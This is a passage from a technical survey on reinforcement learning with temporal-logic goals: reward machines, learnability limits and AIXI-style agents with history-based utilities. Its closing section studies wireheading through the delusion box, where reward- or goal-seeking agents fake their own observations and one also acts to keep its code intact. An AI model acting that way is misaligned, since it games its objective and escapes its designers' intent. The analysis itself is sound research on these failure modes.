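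As with reward machines, the product MDP pairs each environment state with an automaton state. Suppose the car can stay on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road. The product has five reachable pairs: (road, q₀), (station, q₁), (road, q₁), (station, q₂) and (road, q₂).

An end component is a set of pairs, with some of the actions available in each, such that the agent can stay inside forever and get from any pair to any other. It is accepting if it meets the automaton's condition. For a Rabin automaton, this means that it contains a state from some A and none from the matching R. The car has only one accepting end component, consisting of (road, q₁) and the action of staying on the road. With probability 1, a history satisfies the formula if and only if it eventually enters an accepting end component and never leaves.

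The original problem therefore becomes reaching an accepting end component with the highest possible probability. Standard model-checking methods can solve this if the transition probabilities are known. A learning agent doesn't know them, so developers look for a reward that leads it to the same policy model checking would find, whatever the probabilities are.

### Why a discounted reward can prefer the wrong policy

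Giving 1 point for reaching the goal and discounting it can again make the agent prefer a quick gamble to certain success later, and a higher discount factor doesn't always help. Suppose one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Another leads to a waiting room, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Waiting is the best policy for "F goal", since it succeeds with probability 1. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the gamble is worth 0.90 and waiting only about 0.50.

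A discount of 0.999 corrects this, because waiting is then worth about 0.91. But if the chance of leaving the room is 0.1% per step, the value of waiting falls back to about 0.50. Whatever the discount, the agent will gamble if the chance of leaving is low enough.

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids the problem, even if it may depend on the whole history. Their proof uses a similar environment:

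1. If the gamble were certain to succeed and the waiting room had no exit, only the gamble would reach the goal. The reward must therefore give the gamble a higher return, by some gap ε.
2. Because of the discount, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards add up to at most ε/2.
3. If the chance of leaving the waiting room is small enough, the agent is almost certainly still there at step t. Its expected return can then be only slightly more than ε/2 above the return from waiting forever.
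4. The gamble still has the higher return if its chance of success is slightly below 1. But waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so the reward prefers the wrong policy.

The argument works because the designer has to fix the reward before knowing the probabilities. A similar proof covers safety conditions.

Some methods make the discount depend on the automaton's state. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adopts a scheme in which accepting states give a reward of r and have a discount factor of 1 − r, while other states give no reward and have a higher discount factor of 1 − r². An agent that is always in accepting states has a return of exactly 1. If it visits one every ten steps, starting with the first, its return is about 0.56 with r = 0.1 and about 0.92 with r = 0.01. Both histories satisfy the formula, so both should have a return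 of 1, and the second history's return approaches 1 as r shrinks.

But if the visits are 1,000 steps apart, the return with r = 0.01 is only about 0.10. How small r must be depends on the environment. Le and colleagues point out that choosing a suitable discount in such schemes requires knowing the transition probabilities.

### Limit-average rewards need memory

The limit average doesn't weight early steps more heavily, so reaching a goal late scores the same as reaching it early. For "F goal", a reward machine can give 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The expected limit average then equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "G upright", the machine gives 1 at every step until the first fall and 0 from then on.

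A goal such as "serve coffee infinitely often" is harder. Suppose one coffee maker always produces a cup every 1,000 steps, and another produces one at every step but has a 1% chance of never working. The first satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.99. A machine that gives 1 point per cup scores them at 0.001 and 0.99 points per step on average, so it ranks the wrong one higher. It could give a point at each of the 1,000 steps after a cup, but then it would fail for a coffee maker that takes a million steps per cup. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only labels works in every environment. They leave open whether a machine could work if the designer built it for a particular set of states and actions.

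Le and colleagues answered this question, first showing that some memory is necessary. In the petrol station example, a car that visits once and then stays on the road has the same limit average under any Markov reward, R(road, stay, road), as a car that never visits, because one visit doesn't change an infinite average. So if the right policy is optimal, never visiting is optimal too. This holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

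A reward machine that counts visits removes the problem by giving 1 point for each step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise. Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every omega-regular objective in every finite MDP, and that the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities to build it.

The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Giving 1 point at every step inside an accepting end component doesn't ensure that the agent meets the goal. For example, a robot must visit room B infinitely often, and from room A it can either stay or go to B and straight back. The two rooms form an accepting end component, so a robot that stayed in A forever would get a perfect average while failing the goal.

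Le and colleagues therefore select smaller accepting components in which every state has exactly one prescribed action. In this example, the robot must always go from A to B and back. The machine gives 1 point per step while the agent follows the prescribed actions, and no points after its first deviation. It needs only one more state than the automaton.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record every transition of the product that has occurred. It revises the components as the record grows, so an agent that has lost its reward can regain it by discovering a new transition. Keeping this record makes the machine exponentially large. Even the car example, with two environment states, three automaton states and two actions, has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 conceivable transitions and therefore 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) possible records, although very few of them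 can occur.

A policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and the best achievable values are equal. So a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best probability. But the translation doesn't preserve the ranking of worse policies. A robot that stays in A for one step before each trip to B satisfies the formula with certainty, but its average reward is 0.

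To learn an optimal policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems on the product. In round k, the discount is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error shrinks towards zero, and the learning algorithm fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount also eventually passes the critical value above which policies that are optimal for discounted reward are also optimal for average reward. From some round onwards, every policy that the method produces is therefore optimal. The proof gives no bound on how many rounds this takes, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

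### Changing what a formula means

A designer can also change the logic instead of finding a better translation. The simplest change is to evaluate formulas on finite histories, which suits tasks that end. An ordinary finite-state machine can then read the labels and give 1 point at the end if the history satisfies the formula. But some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning. On a finite history, "G F upright" and "F G upright" both mean only that the robot is upright at the last step.

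Discounted logics keep infinite histories but give distant events less weight. Littman and colleagues proposed one in 2017, geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a random deadline. Late success therefore counts for less, which is also a drawback of discounted rewards.

In return, the logic can compare imperfect policies. Suppose one robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and another has a 0.1% chance. Both will eventually fall, so in ordinary LTL both satisfy "G upright" with probability 0. If "always" also has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the first robot reaches the deadline without falling about 50% of the time, and the second about 91%. For a robot that works for a limited time, this is probably closer to what the designer wants. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that a reward machine with discounted rewards can express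 a related logic if all its operators use the same discount factor.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities such as speed or temperature. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can have time limits, as in "return to the charging area within 30 seconds". It also gives each history a robustness score, which measures how well the history satisfies the formula. For "the tilt always stays below 30 degrees", the score is the smallest margin over all steps. A robot that tilts by at most 22 degrees scores 8, and one that reaches a maximum of 35 degrees scores −5. For "eventually", the score is the largest value over time instead of the smallest, and for two statements joined by "and", it is the smaller of their scores.

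Maximising the average score can favour a policy that often violates the formula. A policy that scores 10 half the time and −5 otherwise averages 2.5, which beats a policy that always scores 1, even though it violates the formula in half of its runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore mainly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. The score also depends on the whole history. Earlier methods handled this by adding past states to the current one, which becomes impractical over long periods.

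Bozkurt and colleagues replace this record with a reward machine that has clocks. In one of their examples, the agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new clock, while the machine keeps checking for further departures. To encourage a safety margin, the machine treats measurements near the boundary as uncertain. A position of 3.1 counts as inside with probability 0.6, and the centre counts as inside with probability 1.

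They tested the method on simulated control tasks in which a measured value had to rise above 3, then fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. In the harder version, the value also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of entering either target region. Their agents learned faster than agents that used past states and satisfied the long-horizon formulas more often.

The method's formal guarantee is weaker. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. But a task that takes time to complete can't have a return of 1 under this scheme, because the early steps don't earn the full reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the tasks in their experiments. The number of clocks can also grow without limit, so they set a maximum and count anything beyond it as failure.

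### Following new formulas without retraining

The methods described so far train an agent for one formula. Jackermeier and colleagues train a single agent on many formulas so that it can follow new ones without further training. The agent can't just learn what to do in each automaton state, because a new formula has an automaton the agent has never seen.

Their method searches the new automaton for paths to a loop that contains an accepting state. It describes each step along a path with two short logical formulas, one for what the agent must make true and one for what it must avoid. For example, suppose there are four propositions a, b, c and d, and the automaton advances on any of the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The method shortens this list to "a and not c". An agent that has separately learned to achieve a and to avoid c may be able to combine the two skills, which would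 be harder with four unrelated labels.

A neural network reads the whole sequence of steps, not only the next one. This matters if, for instance, the agent can achieve a by entering a room that locks behind it but must then achieve b outside. Jackermeier and colleagues report that their agents generalised well to new formulas in various complex environments and significantly outperformed earlier methods. A new formula can still use only the propositions the agent was trained with, and someone has to supply the labelling function. Training also maximises average success over a range of formulas, which doesn't guarantee success on any particular one.

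### What each formalism can and cannot express

When Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of writing goals, they found no best choice among discounted reward machines, LTL, and the limit average of a Markov reward. Each can express a ranking of policies that neither of the others can. Three small tasks separate every pair:

| Task | Discounted reward machine | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
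| Stay in a room forever, with all policies that eventually leave equally bad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer one of two routes that lead to the same place, where the agent stays forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank three actions, each repeated forever, as best, middle and worst | Yes | No | Yes |

If an agent in the room task leaves with a small probability at each step, its discounted return approaches that of an agent that never leaves as this probability shrinks. A discounted reward machine therefore can't rank every such agent as low as one that leaves immediately. LTL and the limit average can, because an agent with any fixed chance of leaving will eventually leave.

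The limit average is the same for both routes because they differ for only a few steps. An LTL formula can't rank the three actions. The environment is deterministic, so each policy produces a single history, and the formula can only be true or false of that history.

Combining these tasks gives goals that only one of the three formalisms can express. For example, suppose a designer ranks three routes to the same final place as best, middle and worst. A discounted reward machine can express this ranking, but LTL has too few values and the limit average ignores the difference between the routes. Only LTL can express "take the upper route and then never leave the room". Only the limit average can rank one endless activity above another, and both above any policy that eventually stops.

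These results are consistent with those of Le and colleagues, who combine the limit average with a reward machine and preserve only the optimal policies. Subramani and colleagues use the limit average without a reward machine and require the complete ranking of policies to be preserved.

The comparison covers only stationary policies, which ignore the past. The three tasks in the table still separate the formalisms when policies have memory, but some of the positive results fail. Among stationary policies, a ranking based on how often each transition occurs, with later occurrences discounted, can express anything that a reward machine can. This is no longer true with memory, because two policies can produce the same discounted frequencies with the transitions in a different order, and a reward machine can distinguish them.

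Restricting an agent to stationary policies can make some temporal goals unachievable. A stationary policy for the car has a fixed probability of driving to the station whenever it is on the road. If this probability is zero, the car never visits the station, and otherwise it visits infinitely often. Under any stationary policy, the car therefore has zero probability of visiting exactly once, while a car that remembers whether it has already been there can do so with certainty.

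## What an agent can learn about a history-based goal from finite experience

A reward machine or an automaton specifies an agent's goal, but not how the environment works. If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to estimate them from samples, and some goals depend on events that may be too rare to show up in any sample. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, identified exactly which LTL goals have this problem.

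### The learning standard

Yang and colleagues use a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm collects N sample transitions from an unknown finite MDP and then outputs a policy. It meets the standard if two conditions hold in every finite MDP:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value is within ε of the best possible value.
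- N is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine training runs in ten must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within five percentage points of the best achievable chance. N can't depend on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them in advance.

The theorem is that some algorithm meets this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "Stay upright for the first 100 steps" is learnable in this sense, but "G upright", "F goal" and "F G upright" are not.

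The finitary case follows from earlier results, because the product MDP turns the task into an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon, and algorithms that meet the standard already exist for such problems.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof of the theorem's negative half uses two small environments. In both, a robot is in a room with two levers. Each pull of the good lever opens the exit with probability p, each pull of the bad lever locks the room forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The good lever is on the left in environment 1 and on the right in environment 2. The goal is "F exit". A robot that always pulls the good lever gets out with probability 1.

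1. Under any policy, something eventually happens with probability 1. The pull that opens the exit in one environment would have locked the room in the other, so a policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
2. Suppose nothing happened in any of the N samples. Such samples are equally likely in both environments, so the algorithm chooses its policy in the same way in both. In at least one of them, it therefore fails at least half the time.
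3. The probability that nothing happens in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In that environment, the algorithm's overall chance of failure is then at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.
4. This must be no more than δ, so (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 1,609 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. The environments have three states and two actions in both cases, so the right N can't be calculated from their size alone. Any N the designer chooses is too small for some value of p.

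Better exploration doesn't help, because the proof already allows the algorithm to sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. The proof also allows the learned policy to use the whole history.

The same pair of environments works for other formulas if the states are relabelled. For "G upright", the robot is upright in the room and beyond the exit, but falls over when the room locks. Staying upright forever then means getting out, except in an outcome with probability zero. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a suitable labelling. Each such formula has a pattern that would satisfy (or violate) it if repeated forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, the history can still continue in a way that does the opposite. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

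Discounted rewards avoid the problem because very rare events hardly affect the expected return. If getting out earns 1 point, the discount is 0.99 and p is 0.000001, the best policy has an expected return of about 0.0001 and the worst has 0, so a robot that has learned nothing is already close enough to the best. Under "F exit", a robot that has learned nothing can be certain to fail even when the best policy is certain to succeed.

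### What happens to existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms for LTL goals on two tasks, because a lower bound for specially built environments might not matter much to the algorithms people use. On one task, the two-lever problem, they used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they trained repeatedly and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

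For every p, this success rate rose from about 0 to about 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. They describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. Since p shrank by the same factor from each setting to the next, this is compatible with growth in proportion to 1/p, which is roughly the least that the bound allows. The second task, which came from an earlier case study and had probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, led to the same conclusion. That result is arguably more informative, because nobody had designed the task to be hard to learn. In a real application, the user doesn't know p and so can't tell which of these curves applies to the training run.

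### Goals that can be learned

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a positive result for goals of any form, not just LTL. It requires N to have some limit that depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but that limit need not be polynomial. The two-lever argument shows that no such limit exists for "F exit", so this weaker standard still separates learnable goals from unlearnable ones.

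Every continuous goal provably meets this criterion. By continuity, for any ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps differ in value by at most ε/2. The algorithm ignores everything after step H and scores each history as if a fixed continuation followed. It then treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state and runs a known method for fixed-horizon rewards.

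A second theorem covers computing time as well as samples. If a program can approximate a history's value to any requested accuracy, the goal is learnable with limited computation. The program must stop after reading finitely many steps, so the goal is continuous, and an algorithm can work out H from the program.

The theorems cover many of the goals discussed earlier:

- Discounted reward machines are computable, since one can add up the rewards until the rest are too small to matter.
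- So is the scheme with a reward of r and a discount of 1 − r in accepting states, for any fixed r, although the right r for the original formula still depends on the unknown probabilities.
- Geometric LTL, with its random deadlines, is covered too.
- No reward machine can express the goal of serving exactly as many cups as users request, but if the point at closing time is discounted, the goal is still computable and therefore learnable.

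The last example shows that the amount of memory a goal needs doesn't determine whether it can be learned. The counting goal can be learned to this standard even though it needs unlimited memory, while "F goal" needs only one bit and can't. The limit average isn't continuous, and it is also known to lack such guarantees without further assumptions. Translating a formula into limit-average rewards, as Le and colleagues do, therefore doesn't avoid the 2021 theorem.

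Continuity is sufficient for a goal to be learnable, but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a learnable goal that isn't continuous, although they know of no similar example in the literature. The proof also doesn't give a practical method. With the coffee robot's rewards, a discount of 0.99 and ε = 0.1 points, H is 757 steps, and there are more than 10⁴⁵⁵ histories of that length.

### Assuming something about the environment

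A designer who wants an infinite-horizon goal anyway has to supply extra information or settle for a weaker guarantee.

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability | A lower limit on every nonzero transition probability | Near-optimal policy after a known number of samples |
| Time scale | A limit on how long success or settling down takes | The same |
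| Regret | A lower limit on the probabilities | Average shortfall that shrinks to zero |
| Convergence | Nothing | Optimal policies from some unknown point onwards |
| Prior | A probability for each possible environment | Good results on average over those environments |

Knowing the smallest probability a possible transition can have lets the agent rule out transitions it hasn't seen. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, and an action hasn't led out of a room in 459 tries, the agent can rule out any particular way out by that action with 99% confidence. It can therefore learn which transitions are possible, and this determines where the accepting end components are. It then has to maximize its probability of reaching them.

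*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a time scale instead. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, an agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in such a set twice. The paper takes the largest T over all deterministic policies of this kind. After T steps, the agent has probably settled into the behavior it will continue forever.

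Their algorithm is optimistic. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a given state as if it guaranteed success. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps, updates its estimates and repeats. This optimism leads the agent to explore whatever it hasn't tried enough. The algorithm stops when its policy can reach only well-tested states within T steps. The number of samples grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, which is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem.

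In Perez and colleagues' small grid example, the agent has to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product MDP has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and the theorem guarantees a policy within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they saw it produce was optimal, and they suspect that k is much larger than necessary.

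If the designer knows only the smallest probability, Perez and colleagues provide an upper limit for T:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − pₘᵢₙ^|S|).

In the grid, pₘᵢₙ is 0.2, which gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, although the true value is 19. The guarantee is formally valid, but nobody could collect that much data. So it matters a great deal which quantity the designer knows.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, assume a limit on the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps to the target in the runs that reach it. If this average is 50, at most 5% of successful runs can take longer than 1,000 steps. Ignoring later steps therefore lowers the probability of success by at most five percentage points, and it makes the task finitary. In the two-lever problem, the distance is 1/p, so the limit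 rules out the very small values of p that caused the difficulty.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The players learn separately and keep their observations private, but they have to cooperate during training. Otherwise, an opponent with a move that leads straight to the target could play that move every time. The practice games would all end immediately, and the first player would learn nothing about how a real game goes.

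### Weaker guarantees

A designer can judge an agent by how much it loses while learning, instead of by whether it ends with a good policy. The regret after K episodes is the sum of the gaps between the best possible chance of success and the chance under each episode's policy. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) prove in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* that their algorithm's regret grows roughly like √K, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. The algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, which requires knowing the smallest positive transition probability. It then learns to reach accepting end components while avoiding the others. Each episode has a deadline so that the agent doesn't wait forever to succeed.

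The bound is explicit, so in principle the user can stop training once the average regret is low enough. But average regret is at most 1 for any algorithm, and with 12 states, 4 actions and deadlines of at most 100 steps, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until after more than 800 million episodes. In grid experiments, Majumdar and colleagues found that the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the one by Perez and colleagues.

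Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, assume nothing about the probabilities, but they give up any usable deadline. In stage k, their algorithm sets the assumed smallest probability, the tolerance and the target failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. From some stage onwards, the assumed probability is no higher than the true one, so the usual guarantee applies. The tolerance also eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, and then any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. As in the method of Le and colleagues, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail.

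After some stage, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. This is stronger than vanishing average regret, which allows occasional bad policies forever. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower limit on the gap between policies. For a problem with 12 states, 4 actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/5, that limit is about 10⁻¹⁰³. The tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 343.

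Their experiments went much better than this. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was good.

A prior assigns a probability to each way the environment might work, and the agent updates these probabilities as it learns. This lets it weigh the value of exploring against the value of acting on what it already knows. In the two-lever problem, a designer who thinks p is almost certainly above 0.001 can choose N accordingly and accept failure when it isn't, though the guarantee then depends on how accurate the prior is.

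*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning with an automaton for the temporal logic formula. The state consists of the environment's state, the automaton's state and the agent's current beliefs. Exact planning is usually intractable because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the method uses a tree search that simulates possible futures. The paper supports the method with experiments but gives no bound on the number of samples it needs.

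Hau and Abate trained an agent on a slippery 10 × 10 grid to visit two places in order without entering a forbidden area. It succeeded 99.4% of the time after 75 training episodes, while a method without a model of the environment reached 96.8% after 125. For the goal of visiting two places infinitely often, they counted completed rounds, since no finite test can confirm success. Their agent averaged 4.5 rounds, compared with 3.9 for the other method.

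### Planning when the environment is known

If the designer knows all the probabilities, the agent doesn't need to learn, but finding the best policy can still take too long.

A deterministic Rabin automaton built from a formula of length n can have on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is about four billion for n = 5. This is a worst case, and the petrol station formula needs only three states. Hau and Abate use automata in which the agent chooses some of the jumps, partly to keep the product smaller.

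Once the product MDP exists, planning takes comparatively little computation. Perez and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product for the usual acceptance conditions, including Büchi and Rabin.

In theory, planning is hard because of the formula's length. In 1995 Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that planning for LTL in a known MDP is complete for doubly exponential time, so the worst case is unavoidable. The environment can also be too large by itself, since a state with 30 true-or-false features has about a billion possible values. This is as much of a problem for ordinary rewards.

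### Which limit matters in practice

An agent in an unknown environment usually runs out of data before it runs out of computing power, because people tend to write short formulas and the automata in these experiments are small. Shao (2025) writes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that existing LTL methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because they need very large numbers of samples and it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantees depend. Computation matters more when a good model already exists, as in the analysis of a communication protocol.

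Even when no transition is very rare, data is often scarce because the agent earns no reward until it completes the task, which it seldom does at first. In one of Hau and Abate's tasks, visiting three places in order, an agent that received small rewards for progress through the automaton succeeded 99.8% of the time after 75 episodes. Without those rewards it succeeded 5.7% of the time, and it took 175 episodes to catch up. This reward shaping can fix slow learning, but it can't reveal a transition that the agent has never seen.

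Rare transitions matter most for safety. Suppose a robot must never fall, and one of its movements causes a fall once in a million uses on average. After 100,000 uses in training, the chance that the fault has not appeared is about 90%, yet a robot that keeps using the movement will eventually fall. If the designer asks only that the robot stay upright for 1,000 steps, the goal becomes finitary and the fault adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of failure. A longer deadline brings the goal closer to never falling, but the fault then matters more, and the robot needs more data to find it.

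## AIXI with a utility function over histories

The learning algorithms described so far assume that the environment is a finite MDP. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, assumes only that some computer program could produce the environment's responses. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, but it is the standard model for studying what an agent with a history-based goal would do if it had no limits on memory or computation.

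### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It remembers every past action and percept. In the simplest version, the designer fixes a lifetime of m steps in advance.

An environment is a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI considers every such program and gives it the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one formula, which is easier to read in two parts:

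w(h) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that print the percepts in h when given the actions in h

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ)

Reading the second line from the right:

- w is the weight of a complete history, including everything that has already happened. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing, which is how AIXI learns.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
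- Each Σ adds up the percepts that could arrive at one step, and each max picks the best action at one step. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action.
- The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the history so far, with lengths of 20 and 22 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4:1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pressing a button adds 1 to utility under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, while waiting adds 0.85 under both. With one step left, AIXI waits, because pressing the button adds only 0.8 in expectation. With two steps left, it presses the button. The result reveals which program is right, so AIXI can then press again if it is the shorter one and wait if it is the longer one. This plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.77, compared with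 1.7 for waiting twice. AIXI therefore explores when the expected gain from the information exceeds the immediate loss, without any special rule for exploration.

AIXI already treats the whole history as its state, but its goal is much narrower because the bracketed term in its formula depends only on the rewards. If a person rewards the coffee robot by pressing a button after each wanted cup, AIXI's goal is button presses, and it makes coffee only as long as that is the best way to get them.

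### Replacing the reward with a utility

The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent raises by any available means without connecting them to anything in the world. It proposes replacing the bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility u(h) that assigns a value to every possible history. The rest of the formula can stay unchanged.

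Daniel Dewey made a related argument in 2011. As Hibbard summarises it, reinforcement learning agents will change their environments to get rewards whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. Dewey's alternative was the value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function it should maximise. It assigns probabilities to many candidates, updates them as evidence arrives, and maximises the average:

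u(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over the candidate utility functions U

This is still a utility over histories, because the history determines both the probabilities and the values. The difficult part is now specifying P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about the right utility. If the rule treats whatever people say they want as correct, the agent can score well by persuading them to want something easy.

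Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that needs neither rewards nor a teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau examine several such utilities with a thought experiment in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). A delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that converts the true observation into any other, and the agent receives the result. Ring and Orseau ask which agents would keep using the box after discovering it.

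| Agent | Utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations show that the goal has been reached | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correctly predicted observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | No constant use |

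Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward per step without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would always get the maximum reward of 1 in a world without the box. So the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%.

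The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel. Its utility is a function of the history, as the forum post recommends, but depends only on the observations. This agent may turn to the box even sooner. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes eight steps and faking it takes three observations, the box is the better choice once P exceeds 2³⁻⁸, or about 3%. Alex Mennen raises the same problem in the post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). He argues that an agent that can optimise only its input would, given the chance, hack its input channel to observe only good things.

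The knowledge-seeking agent scores highest on histories that had low probability under its prior, which rule out the most hypotheses. The delusion box doesn't help much, because the agent wrote the box's program and learns nothing from its output. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked.

This first version has a different weakness. Ten tosses of a fair coin make the history 1,024 times less probable, so the agent would value watching coin tosses even though they reveal nothing about how the world works. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) defines a version that doesn't count such noise as information. Even so, few designers want an agent that does nothing but learn.

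Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. Under some further assumptions, the reward-seeking agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because it can program the box to give it the maximum reward for as long as its code is unchanged.

### Utilities that depend on a model of the world

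Hibbard's model-based utilities are an attempt to tie the agent's goals to what is really happening. The agent finds the most probable program that explains its history, infers the likely values of that program's hidden variables, and computes its utility from them. The utility is still a function of the history, which must include the agent's actions because an observation is no evidence if the agent has just reprogrammed its sensors.

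Hibbard tests the idea in a small environment with three on/off variables that follow a fixed cycle, except for a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations.

The agent gains no points by overwriting its observations, since the points depend on the hidden variable. Overwriting them also makes its guesses worse, because after 50 steps without true observations, the chance that the cycle has continued undisturbed is only about 61%. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it never uses its delusion box.

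The proof covers only this example, not model-based utilities in general. If the environment were deterministic, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything and would have no reason to keep observing. The designer also has to describe the target before anyone knows what the learned model will look like. In the example, "the variable that I don't observe" happens to match exactly one thing, but "the user has the coffee they asked for" is much harder to locate inside an arbitrary program. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent has no usable goal. The agent is also only as safe as its model is accurate. Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

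An agent's incentive to use the delusion box depends on whether its utility function uses the history as evidence about the world or treats the observations as the goal. It depends less on whether the goal is a reward or a utility.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

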